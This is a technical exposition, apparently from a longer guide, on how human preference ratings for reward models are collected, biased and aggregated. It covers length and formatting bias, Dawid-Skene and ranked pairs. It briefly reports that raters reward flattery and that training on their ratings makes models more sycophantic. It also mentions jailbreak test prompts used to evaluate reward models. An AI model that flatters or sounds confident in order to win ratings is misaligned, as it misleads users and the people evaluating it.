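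Two of the models had learned from people's ratings, and one of them also adapted to each individual. The model that adapted scored 1.46 points higher on average, a small but statistically significant difference, while the rankings showed no reliable difference between the two.

The form of rating used in evaluation can also change which training method seems to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both collected from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. Human judges then compared the results with answers from an older OpenAI model. When the judges chose between answers, training on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 points and training on scores raised it by 5.3. When they scored each answer instead, the gains were about 4 points for training on choices and 5 for training on scores.

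Choosing the better of two answers is usually quicker than scoring each one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, telling it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, such as precision and depth. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, alternated from task to task between scoring each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria worth points, and choosing the better of two answers. Their choices favoured the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time, and their rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A choice took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7.

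The rubrics often failed to distinguish the answers. When the researchers compared answers of different quality on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Better rubrics might have narrowed the gap. The success of the choices may also reflect length, since the better answer was almost always the longer one.

### What sways a rating

**Length.** To test whether length explained the lawyers' choices, Yang and colleagues had 12 of them judge 300 pairs again. They kept each excellent answer unchanged and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than it. The share of choices for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so most choices went to the weaker one.

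The researchers split this effect with a simple model. Let L be the percentage points that an answer gains from being longer, and Q the points that the excellent answer gains from everything else. Then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 before the change, and 50 + Q − L = 43.7 after it,

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing went with length. This is not all bias, because a longer legal answer may cover more issues, and the rewritten answers may have improved in other ways. The estimate of Q is also rough, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 13.2. If the lengths were balanced, the model predicts that the lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time, which is close to what the rubrics achieved on the full set. The team did not test the rubrics on the lengthened answers, so it remains unclear how much of the advantage of choices comes from length.

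Longer answers were also more likely to be favourites in *PRISM-X*. Each extra 100 characters in a model's first answer multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. Among four otherwise equally attractive answers, one that was 100 characters longer would see its chance rise from 25% to about 34%. This is a correlation, since nobody varied length alone. The answers were short, averaging about 260 to 355 characters, so another 100 made a visible difference. In the data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Bansal and colleagues found no discernible difference in length between preferred and rejected answers. Because raters don't always favour length, builders should check for the effect in their own data before correcting for it.

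**Flattery and friendliness.** Kirk and colleagues had a language model score each conversation on four traits from 1 to 10. With length held constant, each extra point for specific, tailored content was associated with a 4.88-point increase in people's ratings. The increase was 2.25 points for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, and 1.11 for acting like a friend. These are correlations too, but the models trained on people's earlier ratings also scored higher on all three traits than the models without that training. It seems that raters reward flattery and that training on their ratings makes models more flattering.

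**Formatting.** *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a small test in which two people compared 30 pairs of answers. Each pair had one answer in plain prose and one with headings, bullet points and bold type. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, but the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so they may have had no preference. Four of the five language models that judged the same pairs chose the formatted version at rates 17 to 40 points higher, which suggests that people like formatting less than language models do.

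An answer's position on the screen has little effect on how people rate it. Kirk and colleagues randomised the positions of their four models, so each position would have won 25% of the time if position had no effect. The first three won 24.1%, 23.2% and 24.1%, and the last won 28.6%, a small but statistically significant advantage. In the data used for *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the order was also random, people chose the second of two answers almost exactly half the time. The average rating in HelpSteer3-Preference was −0.003, almost exactly the midpoint of its scale from −3 to 3. Randomising the order is easy and keeps any remaining effect from consistently favouring one model.

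**Confident tone.** In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to respond authoritatively or cautiously, or to use simple or complex language. One group of crowd workers marked errors in the answers, another gave overall scores from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers sounded. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

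The crowd workers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may simply sound more confident. The gap in error detection is stronger evidence that assertiveness sways raters, though the researchers' own checks were not fully independent.

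*PRISM-X* found that whether a model took clear positions or hedged made no detectable difference to people's scores, and only a slight difference to which model they ranked first. This doesn't contradict the finding that a confident tone hides mistakes, because taking a position isn't the same as sounding authoritative, and these people were judging what they liked rather than looking for errors.

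In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark ten types of error and another give overall scores. They estimated that refusing to answer lowered scores the most. Factual errors, which take more work to spot than refusals, lowered scores much less, as did misrepresenting the request.

The same experiment included answers that belonged to a different request. Raters rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their bad overall impression had affected how they rated separate attributes. This is a weakness of attribute scores in general, since scores for different attributes may partly reflect the same overall impression.

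### What guidelines can settle

The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference address several of these problems directly. When the criteria conflict, raters are to weigh them in this order:

1. overall helpfulness;
2. correctness, above all whether the answer does what the user asked and whether its facts are right;
3. clarity, including suitable formatting;
4. length, only if the answers are tied on everything above;
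5. complexity of language, again only to break a tie.

Under this order, a rater who spots the mistake in the rice example must prefer A, however much they like B's tips. Under a further rule, an entirely correct answer is "much better" than one with a major mistake. These rules don't help a rater who doesn't know about rice and sees no reason to look it up. Raters may search the web, but that is useful only when something seems doubtful, and a confident answer raises fewer doubts.

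Guidelines are most useful for cases that the builders can foresee. Wang and colleagues used a question about who won the 2024 European football championship. Raters should prefer an answer that names the right winner but gets the date and city wrong over one that gets only the winner wrong, because they are to weigh the harm done by mistakes instead of counting them. Under another rule, an English answer to a Chinese request loses 2 points for clarity, because the user probably reads English, and a Japanese answer loses 4. If a question rests on a false premise, raters should generally prefer the answer that points this out.

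Even these detailed rules leave a lot to the rater's judgment. The first criterion, overall helpfulness, summarizes all the others, so the order begins with a general impression. The bands for strength overlap, so a gap of exactly 2 points can count as either "better" or "much better". A large difference in readability can justify "much better", as can a major factual mistake, and the rater decides what counts as large or major.

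In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare raters' freedom to decide which answer is better to a judge's discretion in law. Raters have this freedom when principles conflict or when no principle settles which answer is better. In the paper's example, a user who feels tired and can't concentrate asks a chatbot why. A rater might want the answer to be accurate, refer the user to a doctor and avoid causing alarm. The rater's preferred answer will depend on which of these aims comes first, but the stored choice doesn't show which one did. Buyl and colleagues measured this freedom in two safety datasets and concluded that raters had too much of it and often used it arbitrarily.

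Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short tasks and a small pilot study. The pilot should show whether raters disagree because the instructions are unclear, which the builder can fix, or because they hold different views, which instructions should not remove. Adding rules does not always help, because rigid definitions of vague concepts can stop raters from using the understanding the builder wanted from them. Kraus and Kroll cite a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose researchers defined television violence so strictly that raters agreed closely but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as a crime series full of fights.

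## How are several people's ratings combined into one label?

When raters disagree about a pair, the builder needs a label aggregation rule to combine their ratings. The same ratings can produce different winners under different rules.

### Majority vote

The simplest rule is to store the answer that most raters chose. How much this helps depends on how often a single rater is wrong, which nobody can observe directly without an answer key. The agreement rate reveals it only under some strong assumptions. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each rater picks it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

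agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.726 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + 0.672) / 2 = 0.836.

Each contractor would be right about 83.6% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.585 + 0.344 ≈ 0.928.

Three raters would therefore raise the accuracy of the labels to about 92.8%, and five to 96.6%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. The encyclopedia article *Jury Theorems* explains that when competent, independent people vote between two options, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

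The equation for p has a second solution, 0.164, because raters who are usually wrong agree just as often as raters who are usually right. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), give the extreme case of two raters who always choose the wrong option and so agree 100% of the time.

A majority label also hides how close the vote was. If three raters split 2–1, two of the votes cancel out, so the label is only as reliable as one rater's opinion, which is right 83.6% of the time. If they are unanimous, the label is right 99.3% of the time. The dataset records both results as "A preferred". Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, criticize standard training for treating a 3–2 vote exactly like a 5–0 vote.

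The assumption that raters judge independently is the hardest to defend. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that independence requires the truth to be the latest common cause of all the votes. Jurors usually share a later cause, the evidence, and misleading evidence can fool all of them at once. Raters similarly share the text of the two answers. If an answer's confident tone stops one rater from noticing that its advice to leave rice out overnight is wrong, it will probably stop others too.

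Suppose that something in the answers misleads every rater on 10% of comparisons, and that raters err independently on the rest. For two raters to agree 72.6% of the time, each must be right on 81.3% of the other comparisons, or 73.1% of all comparisons. A majority of three is then right 81.7% of the time, compared with 92.8% if all errors were independent, and adding raters can't raise that 81.7% above 90%.

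The calculation is meaningless when a comparison has no right answer. Suppose everyone agrees on 45.2% of comparisons, while tastes are evenly split on the other 54.8%. Two raters again agree 72.6% of the time (0.452 + 0.548/2), without anyone making a mistake. On the contested comparisons, the majority label records only which side happened to have more raters. Counting unanimous votes among three raters wouldn't reveal which of these accounts is true, because under all of them the three would agree on 58.9% of comparisons.

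### Averaging after trimming

A majority vote ignores how strongly people feel. HelpSteer3-Preference keeps some of that information. Wang and colleagues combined the three to five ratings on each item, which run from −3 to 3 with no 0, in four steps:

1. Drop the item if any rater said that neither answer was valid.
2. Keep the three ratings that are closest to one another.
3. Drop the item if those three span more than 2 points.
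4. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.

If five people give the ratings −3, −1, 2, 2 and 3, the closest three are 2, 2 and 3, which span 1 point. Their average is 2.33, which rounds to a label of 2, meaning that answer 2 is better. The mean of all five ratings is 0.6, which would round to 1, or "slightly better". Trimming made the label stronger because it removed the ratings of both people who preferred answer 1.

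Trimming works well if the outlying ratings are mistakes. But if the ratings are for the two answers about freezing rice, and the rater who entered −3 was the only one to notice the advice to leave the pot out overnight, trimming removes the most useful of the five ratings. Wang and colleagues drop items with a wide spread because it suggests that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important, but the spread doesn't show which raters missed it.

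Step 3 can never remove an item with five ratings. Because the scale has no 0, at least three of the five ratings must fall on the same side, and three ratings on the same side never span more than 2 points. Suppose people are evenly split on a pair and hold firm opinions, of 2 or 3 points either way. With three raters, step 3 keeps the pair only if all three choose the same side, which happens a quarter of the time. With five raters, it always keeps the pair, with a firm label for whichever side had more votes.

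The last step removes milder disagreement. If the three kept ratings include both sides, they can only be −1s and 1s, since any other mix would span more than 2 points. Their average is then ⅓ or −⅓, which rounds to 0. Wang and colleagues release these items but leave them out of reward model training. For every pair used in that training, the three kept ratings are therefore on the same side, even if the original five were split three to two.

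### Ranked pairs

For OpenAssistant, Kilcher and colleagues had to merge several volunteers' rankings of the same answers, because preferences vary too much to build a general assistant on one person's ranking. The obvious way to merge the rankings is to take the majority on each pair of answers, but this doesn't always produce an order. Suppose nine people rank three answers:

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
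|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

When nine people rank three answers, the majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person's ranking is consistent. For example, A might beat B by 6 votes to 3, B beat C by 7 to 2, and C beat A by 5 to 4. If the builder stored these three majorities as preference pairs, a reward model could do no better than give all three answers the same score.

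Kilcher and colleagues use a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. It accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would complete a cycle:

1. Sort the winning sides by votes: B over C (7), A over B (6), C over A (5).
2. Lock in B over C.
3. Lock in A over B, which doesn't conflict with it.
4. Skip C over A, because A is already above B and B above C.
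5. Read off the order: A, B, C.

A ranks first even though five of the nine people preferred C to A. No ranking can agree with all three majorities, so the method disregards the smallest one.

When three people each rank three answers, a cycle can arise only if every majority is 2 to 1. The majorities are then all the same size, so an arbitrary tie-break decides the order. This should be uncommon, because three people ranking at random would produce a cycle 1 time in 18, and real raters agree more than random rankings do. When a request has only two answers, ranked pairs is the same as a majority vote.

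The merged ranking keeps the order but not the vote margins. In the example, B's 7–2 win over C and A's 6–3 win over B each become one step in the ranking, which does not show that most people disagreed with placing A above C.

### Pooling every comparison

A builder can also skip the merging and put every rating into the training data as a separate preference pair. If six people prefer A and four prefer B, the reward model trains on six pairs that favour A and four that favour B. Fitting the reward model then combines these ratings by an implicit rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted this way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all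 pairs, and a model that can give each answer any score.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. These are the shares who prefer the answer on the left to the one at the top:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats each rival by 60% to 40%, but B has the highest total and wins the pooled fit.

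The reason lies in the condition that holds when the training loss reaches its minimum. For every answer a,

Σ σ(r_a − r_c) = Σ p(a, c), summed over the other answers c,

where p(a, c) is the share of raters who prefer a to c. On the left is the total that the scores predict for answer a, and on the right is its actual total. Because σ rises with r_a, an answer with a higher total must have a higher score. In the example, the best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. They predict that 42% of raters will choose A over B, when 60% actually do. The fit has only one number for each answer, and B's number has to account for its unanimous win over C as well as its loss to A.

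B isn't obviously the wrong choice, because nobody puts it last, while 40% of raters put A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Borda count favours answers with broad acceptance over answers with a narrower majority behind them. They also give the classic criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

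How ratings are combined can determine how a trained model behaves. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which a majority prefers one answer to every other, yet a fully optimised model always produces a different one. The usual penalty for moving away from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model reduces this effect.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting changes the voting rule, even though it seems like routine data cleaning. The stored labels become A over B, A over C and B over C, so A wins instead of B. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce their ratings to majority votes in this way, and that the result is the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win.

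When each pair has only one rating, as in most of InstructGPT's data, every share in the table is 0 or 1, and the Borda count also becomes a count of contests won. This helps explain a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues, summarised in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), that the fit respects pairwise majorities when each comparison has one rater. But each majority is then one person's rating, so the result doesn't guarantee that the model follows what most people would have said.

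The pooled fit also depends on which other answers the raters saw. Without C in the example, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. Including C puts B first, even though C doesn't win a majority against either A or B. If the model that wrote the answers had also produced a slightly reworded version of C, B's lead over A in average share would double, from 0.1 to 0.2.

Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk with language models, which often produce the same answer in many wordings. Near-copies are harder to merge than exact ones. One remedy they describe gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, so that a cluster of paraphrases counts roughly as one answer. The builder still has to choose how to measure closeness, and that choice affects the weights. Ranked pairs avoids the problem for exact copies.

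#### What pooling hides

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects ratings but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. In their hypothetical example, a company collects feedback on a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for students from low-income families. The reward model therefore learns to score information about the grant low, even though some students need it.

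For example, suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10 points. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2 points, so including the information does more good than harm. But when users compare the two responses, 80% prefer the one without it. Asking each user to score the benefit would show that the gains outweigh the losses, if people used the scale honestly and in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

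Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the 60–40 example, the larger group could report the ranking A, C, B. The totals would become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so the group's favourite, A, would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who give feedback on a product they rely on might.

Distributional preference learning (DPL), the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, keeps a trace of the disagreement. Instead of one score, the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. In the simpler of two versions, this is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

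P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. A wide distribution suggests that people, or the instructions they followed, would disagree about the answer. It does not mean that the model needs more data.

The team tested DPL on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters judged which answer was more helpful in half of the comparisons and which was less harmful in the other half. Pooling the comparisons hides which question each rater was answering. The team then gave the reward models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot comply with requests it should refuse.

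| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers the harmful answer | Matches raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL with fixed scores, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL with fixed scores, using the 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its range of scores. DPL didn't help by itself, and its mean scores favoured harmful answers more often than the standard model's did. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2, because it is helpful but dangerous, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but at the 1st percentile, 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, it scores −3.2 and the refusal scores −0.2.

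DPL also detected that the data mixed two questions. In the version with normal distributions, the answers explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. All these tests were of reward models, so they don't show how a chatbot trained with DPL would behave. Being cautious about contested answers also makes more sense for safety than for the Pell Grant, which a cautious model might avoid mentioning because people disagree about it.

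### Estimating each rater's reliability

The rules so far weight every rater equally. If one rater is right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time, the majority is right only 81.6% of the time. The builder would do better to follow the best rater alone, but usually doesn't know who that is.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed the problem of combining ratings for patient records, where the true facts may be unknown. They assume that each item has a true label and give each rater j a confusion matrix C_j, where C_j(t, k) is the probability that the rater enters k when the true label is t. A further parameter, π_t, is the share of items whose true label is t.

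Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates the true labels and the raters' matrices together when neither is known. It starts with a guess at the labels, such as the majority votes. It then alternates between estimating the matrices by comparing each rater's answers with the current labels and using those matrices to infer new labels.

**Expectation step.** Estimate the probability of each possible truth for each item, using the current matrices:

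P(truth = t) ∝ π_t × C_1(t, k_1) × C_2(t, k_2) × …, with one factor for each rater of the item.

Suppose A and B are equally common truths. Two raters of accuracy 0.6 say A, and one of accuracy 0.95 says B. The two products are

- A: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018;
- B: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152.

The probability of B is 0.152 / (0.018 + 0.152) ≈ 0.89, so the model's label is B, even though the majority chose A. Outweighing the best rater would take eight raters of accuracy 0.6, all choosing A.

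**Maximisation step.** Estimate each rater's matrix again, using the probabilities from the expectation step as if they were partial answers:

C_j(t, k) = (sum of P(truth = t) over the items where rater j entered k) / (sum of P(truth = t) over all items that rater j rated).

The new π_t is the average of P(truth = t) over all items. Here is the calculation for a rater with four items:

| Item | P(truth = A) | P(truth = B) | Rater's choice |
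|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | A |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | A |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | A |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | B |

The probabilities of A add up to 2.1, and 2.0 of that comes from items where the rater chose A, so C(A, A) = 2.0/2.1 = 0.95. The probabilities of B add up to 1.9, and 0.9 of that comes from the item where the rater chose B, so C(B, B) = 0.9/1.9 = 0.47. This rater leans towards A, so their vote for A is weak evidence that A is correct. Their vote for B is stronger evidence, because it is about ten times as likely when B is correct as when A is.

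The two steps repeat until the estimates settle, a process Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure". Each round makes the observed ratings at least as probable as before, but the process can settle on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

Passonneau and Carpenter used the model to label the senses of 45 English words in context, with up to 25 crowd workers per item. They got a probability for every label, at less than half the cost of trained annotators. They also explain that if a rater isn't trying and enters the first option nine times in ten regardless of the correct label, the rows of that rater's matrix are identical, so their votes cancel out of the calculation.

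The matrices are less informative for preference pairs than for word senses. The labels "answer 1" and "answer 2" only mark positions, so a matrix can show that a rater favours the first answer or often enters a tie, but not that the rater favours long answers, because the model doesn't include answer length.

#### Where the estimates go wrong

The model assumes that raters make mistakes independently of one another, given an item's true label. If a confident tone fools most raters, the model treats their shared mistake as the true label and the few who notice the error as unreliable. It then gives those few less weight on other items, which can make it less accurate than a majority vote.

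A shared taste has the same effect. Suppose 60% of raters consistently prefer short answers and 40% consistently prefer long ones. The model will probably treat the larger group's preference as correct. If the smaller group disagrees with the larger one on most items, the model estimates the smaller group's accuracy at below one half and counts those raters' votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

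Estimates are also weak when each rater shares few items with others. Even with a perfect answer key, a rater who gets 16 of 20 items right has an estimated accuracy of 80%, plus or minus about 18 points. EM has to infer the key from other raters, whose own accuracies may be just as uncertain. HelpSteer3-Preference has only a couple of dozen ratings per rater, and each rater's matrix for three options (A, B or a tie) has six separate numbers to estimate. Some newer methods use statistics on how three raters' labels occur together, but *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that these statistics are hard to estimate accurately when ratings are scarce.

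A common remedy is to pull each rater's estimates towards the average for all raters, strongly at first and less as their ratings accumulate. Suppose the average accuracy is 65% and the builder gives it the weight of 20 ratings, 13 of them correct. A newcomer who gets four of five items right is then estimated to be (4 + 13)/25 = 68% accurate instead of 80%, and one who gets only one right is estimated at 56% instead of 20%.

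*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) reports that this hierarchical version generally predicts better than the original. In simulations of people identifying animal species from recordings, *Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (2024) found that hierarchical models estimated raters' abilities much better, especially when each recording had few labels.

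#### A test on preference data

Huang and colleagues applied the original Dawid–Skene model to preference pairs in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). They reduced each rating to "A is better", "B is better" or a tie, and ran EM to infer a label for every pair. They then dropped the pairs labeled as ties and gave each remaining pair a training weight.

The weight depends on how far reliable raters agree. Each rater's reliability q is the average of the correct entries in their matrix. Among the raters who chose a side, let P be the share of total reliability behind answer A. Then

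H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), and weight = ½(tanh(1 − H) + 1).

H is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the two sides balance. With four equally reliable raters, the formula gives a weight of 0.88 to a 4–0 vote, 0.59 to a 3–1 vote and 0.50 to a 2–2 vote. An evenly split pair therefore counts more than half as much as a unanimous one, if the model has inferred a winner for it. One such pair consisted of two answers to a question about how to keep food warm. Two raters chose each answer, and the model inferred a winner from differences in the raters' estimated reliability.

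The team used two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs and 227 raters. Each pair has four ratings, which averages about 184 per rater. HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, has 11,824 usable pairs but no record of who gave which rating, so the researchers treated every pair's first rating as coming from one rater, every second rating as coming from another, and so on up to six. Each of these six may combine many people, so the HelpSteer2 results are weak evidence on whether estimating individual reliability helps.

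Huang and colleagues trained two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. They compared each with and without RGPO on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges answers against those of an older GPT-4 model. Without RGPO, every rater counted equally. These are the results for Llama with DPO on MultiPref:

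| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | The same, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.6% | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| DPO | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO with RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| RGPO without reliability estimates | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without weights | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |

Across both datasets, both models and all three training methods, RGPO raised 32 of 36 scores and lowered four. Fifteen of the increases were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. Most of the gain came from the inferred labels, and the weights added little.

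Without RGPO, SimPO training on HelpSteer2 lowered Llama's unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate to 12.3%, well below that of the untrained model. RGPO brought it back only to 25.6%. Qwen stayed below its starting point on all three measures even with RGPO. A builder with that dataset would have done better to choose another training method or leave Qwen as it was.

It is unclear how much of RGPO's benefit comes from knowing which raters are reliable. On MultiPref, RGPO classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every rater counted equally, which left 7,424 pairs for training instead of 9,177. Removing contested pairs may help by itself. Huang and colleagues also tried removing ratings whose raters had reported low confidence. This helped less than RGPO, but it was a much milder filter, removing only about 4% of ratings. A stronger check would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing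 those with the closest votes. The smaller dataset probably also explains why training was about 19% faster, though Huang and colleagues attribute the speedup partly to cleaner data.

Raters' estimated reliability on MultiPref averaged 0.65, but some scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that most of these raters had rated very few pairs, which makes their estimates less dependable. The researchers describe the inferred label as a statistical summary and not necessarily the one correct answer, but the calculation still counts every rating that differs from it as an error.

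### What each rule assumes and discards

In the 60–40 example, majority votes and ranked pairs choose A, while a pooled fit chooses B. Which rule to use depends partly on why the builder thinks raters disagree. Dawid–Skene suits cases where raters make errors and differ in skill, provided that each has rated enough items. Where people want different things, no rule can find a correct label, and the builder is choosing whose preferences to follow. Releasing every rating with an anonymous rater number lets others make that choice differently, which HelpSteer2's users can't fully do.

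| Rule | What it assumes | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Every rater deserves equal weight | The size of the majority, strength of feeling, and who voted which way |
| Trimmed average | Points on the scale are evenly spaced, and ratings far from the rest are mistakes | Outlying ratings, including well-founded ones |
| Ranked pairs | A smaller majority should give way to larger ones in a cycle | The margins, and any majority that it skips |
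| Pooled Bradley–Terry fit | One score per answer can describe everybody's choices | Who gave each rating, and majorities that conflict with the Borda order |
| Dawid–Skene | Each item has one true label, and raters err independently | Minority tastes, which it treats as errors, and strength of feeling |

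## What does agreement between raters say about label quality?

Dataset builders rarely have an answer key for their labels, so they usually report how often raters agree with one another. High agreement is a good sign if it comes from raters recognising the better answer, but it can also come from a bias they share or from deleting ratings that differ from the rest.

### How to measure agreement

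Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters enter the same thing. Suppose two people judge the same 100 pairs of answers:

| | Rater 2 chooses A | Rater 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses A | 45 | 15 |
| Rater 1 chooses B | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 75 pairs, so the observed agreement P_o is 0.75. Some of this would happen even if neither of them read the answers. Rater 1 chooses A 60% of the time and rater 2 chooses it 55% of the time. By chance, both would choose A on 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of the pairs and both would choose B on 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, so the chance agreement P_e is 0.51. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from chance towards perfect agreement:

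κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.66, so the second decimal place means little.

Kappa depends on how evenly the raters use the options. If two raters compare 100 pairs of answers, both choosing A 70 times, both choosing B 5 times and disagreeing on the other 25, they agree on 75% of pairs. But chance agreement is 0.71, so kappa is only 0.14. This matters more for labels such as "harmful" that apply to few answers than for preference pairs shown in random order, where chance agreement is close to one half.

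On an ordered scale, a gap of one point is less serious than a gap of four. Quadratic weighted kappa takes this into account:

κ_w = 1 − (mean squared difference between two raters on the same item) / (mean squared difference expected by chance).

A four-point gap then counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, α = 1 − D_o / D_e. Here D_o measures how much the raters actually disagreed, and D_e how much they would disagree by chance. The builder chooses how to measure disagreement: 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch if the options are unordered, or the squared difference if they form a scale. Alpha calculates chance disagreement from everyone's pooled ratings, and it works with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. On the 100 pairs above, it also comes to 0.49.

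| Data | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered options | Cohen's kappa |
| Two raters, ordered scale | Weighted kappa |
| Many raters, each judging only some of the items | Krippendorff's alpha |

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends choosing a measure to fit the data in this way, and calls percentage agreement a useful baseline to report alongside it. Researchers often label ranges of kappa "moderate" or "substantial", but James notes that these words have no universally accepted thresholds.

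### How HelpSteer2's agreement rose

NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset had one rating per answer, so nobody could measure agreement between raters. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, relied instead on training and review. About 200 raters took a training course that ended with a test on 35 answers, and Scale AI had at least two people review each rating.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a more expensive procedure with about 1,000 raters in the United States. At least three of them scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other attributes. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people scored the answer. Each answer had 3.41 raters on average, which implies that about a fifth needed the extra two. Raters scored both answers to a request one after the other, so that a much better answer would get a much higher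 score.

The team reported quadratic weighted kappa at three stages:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After dropping disputed items | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

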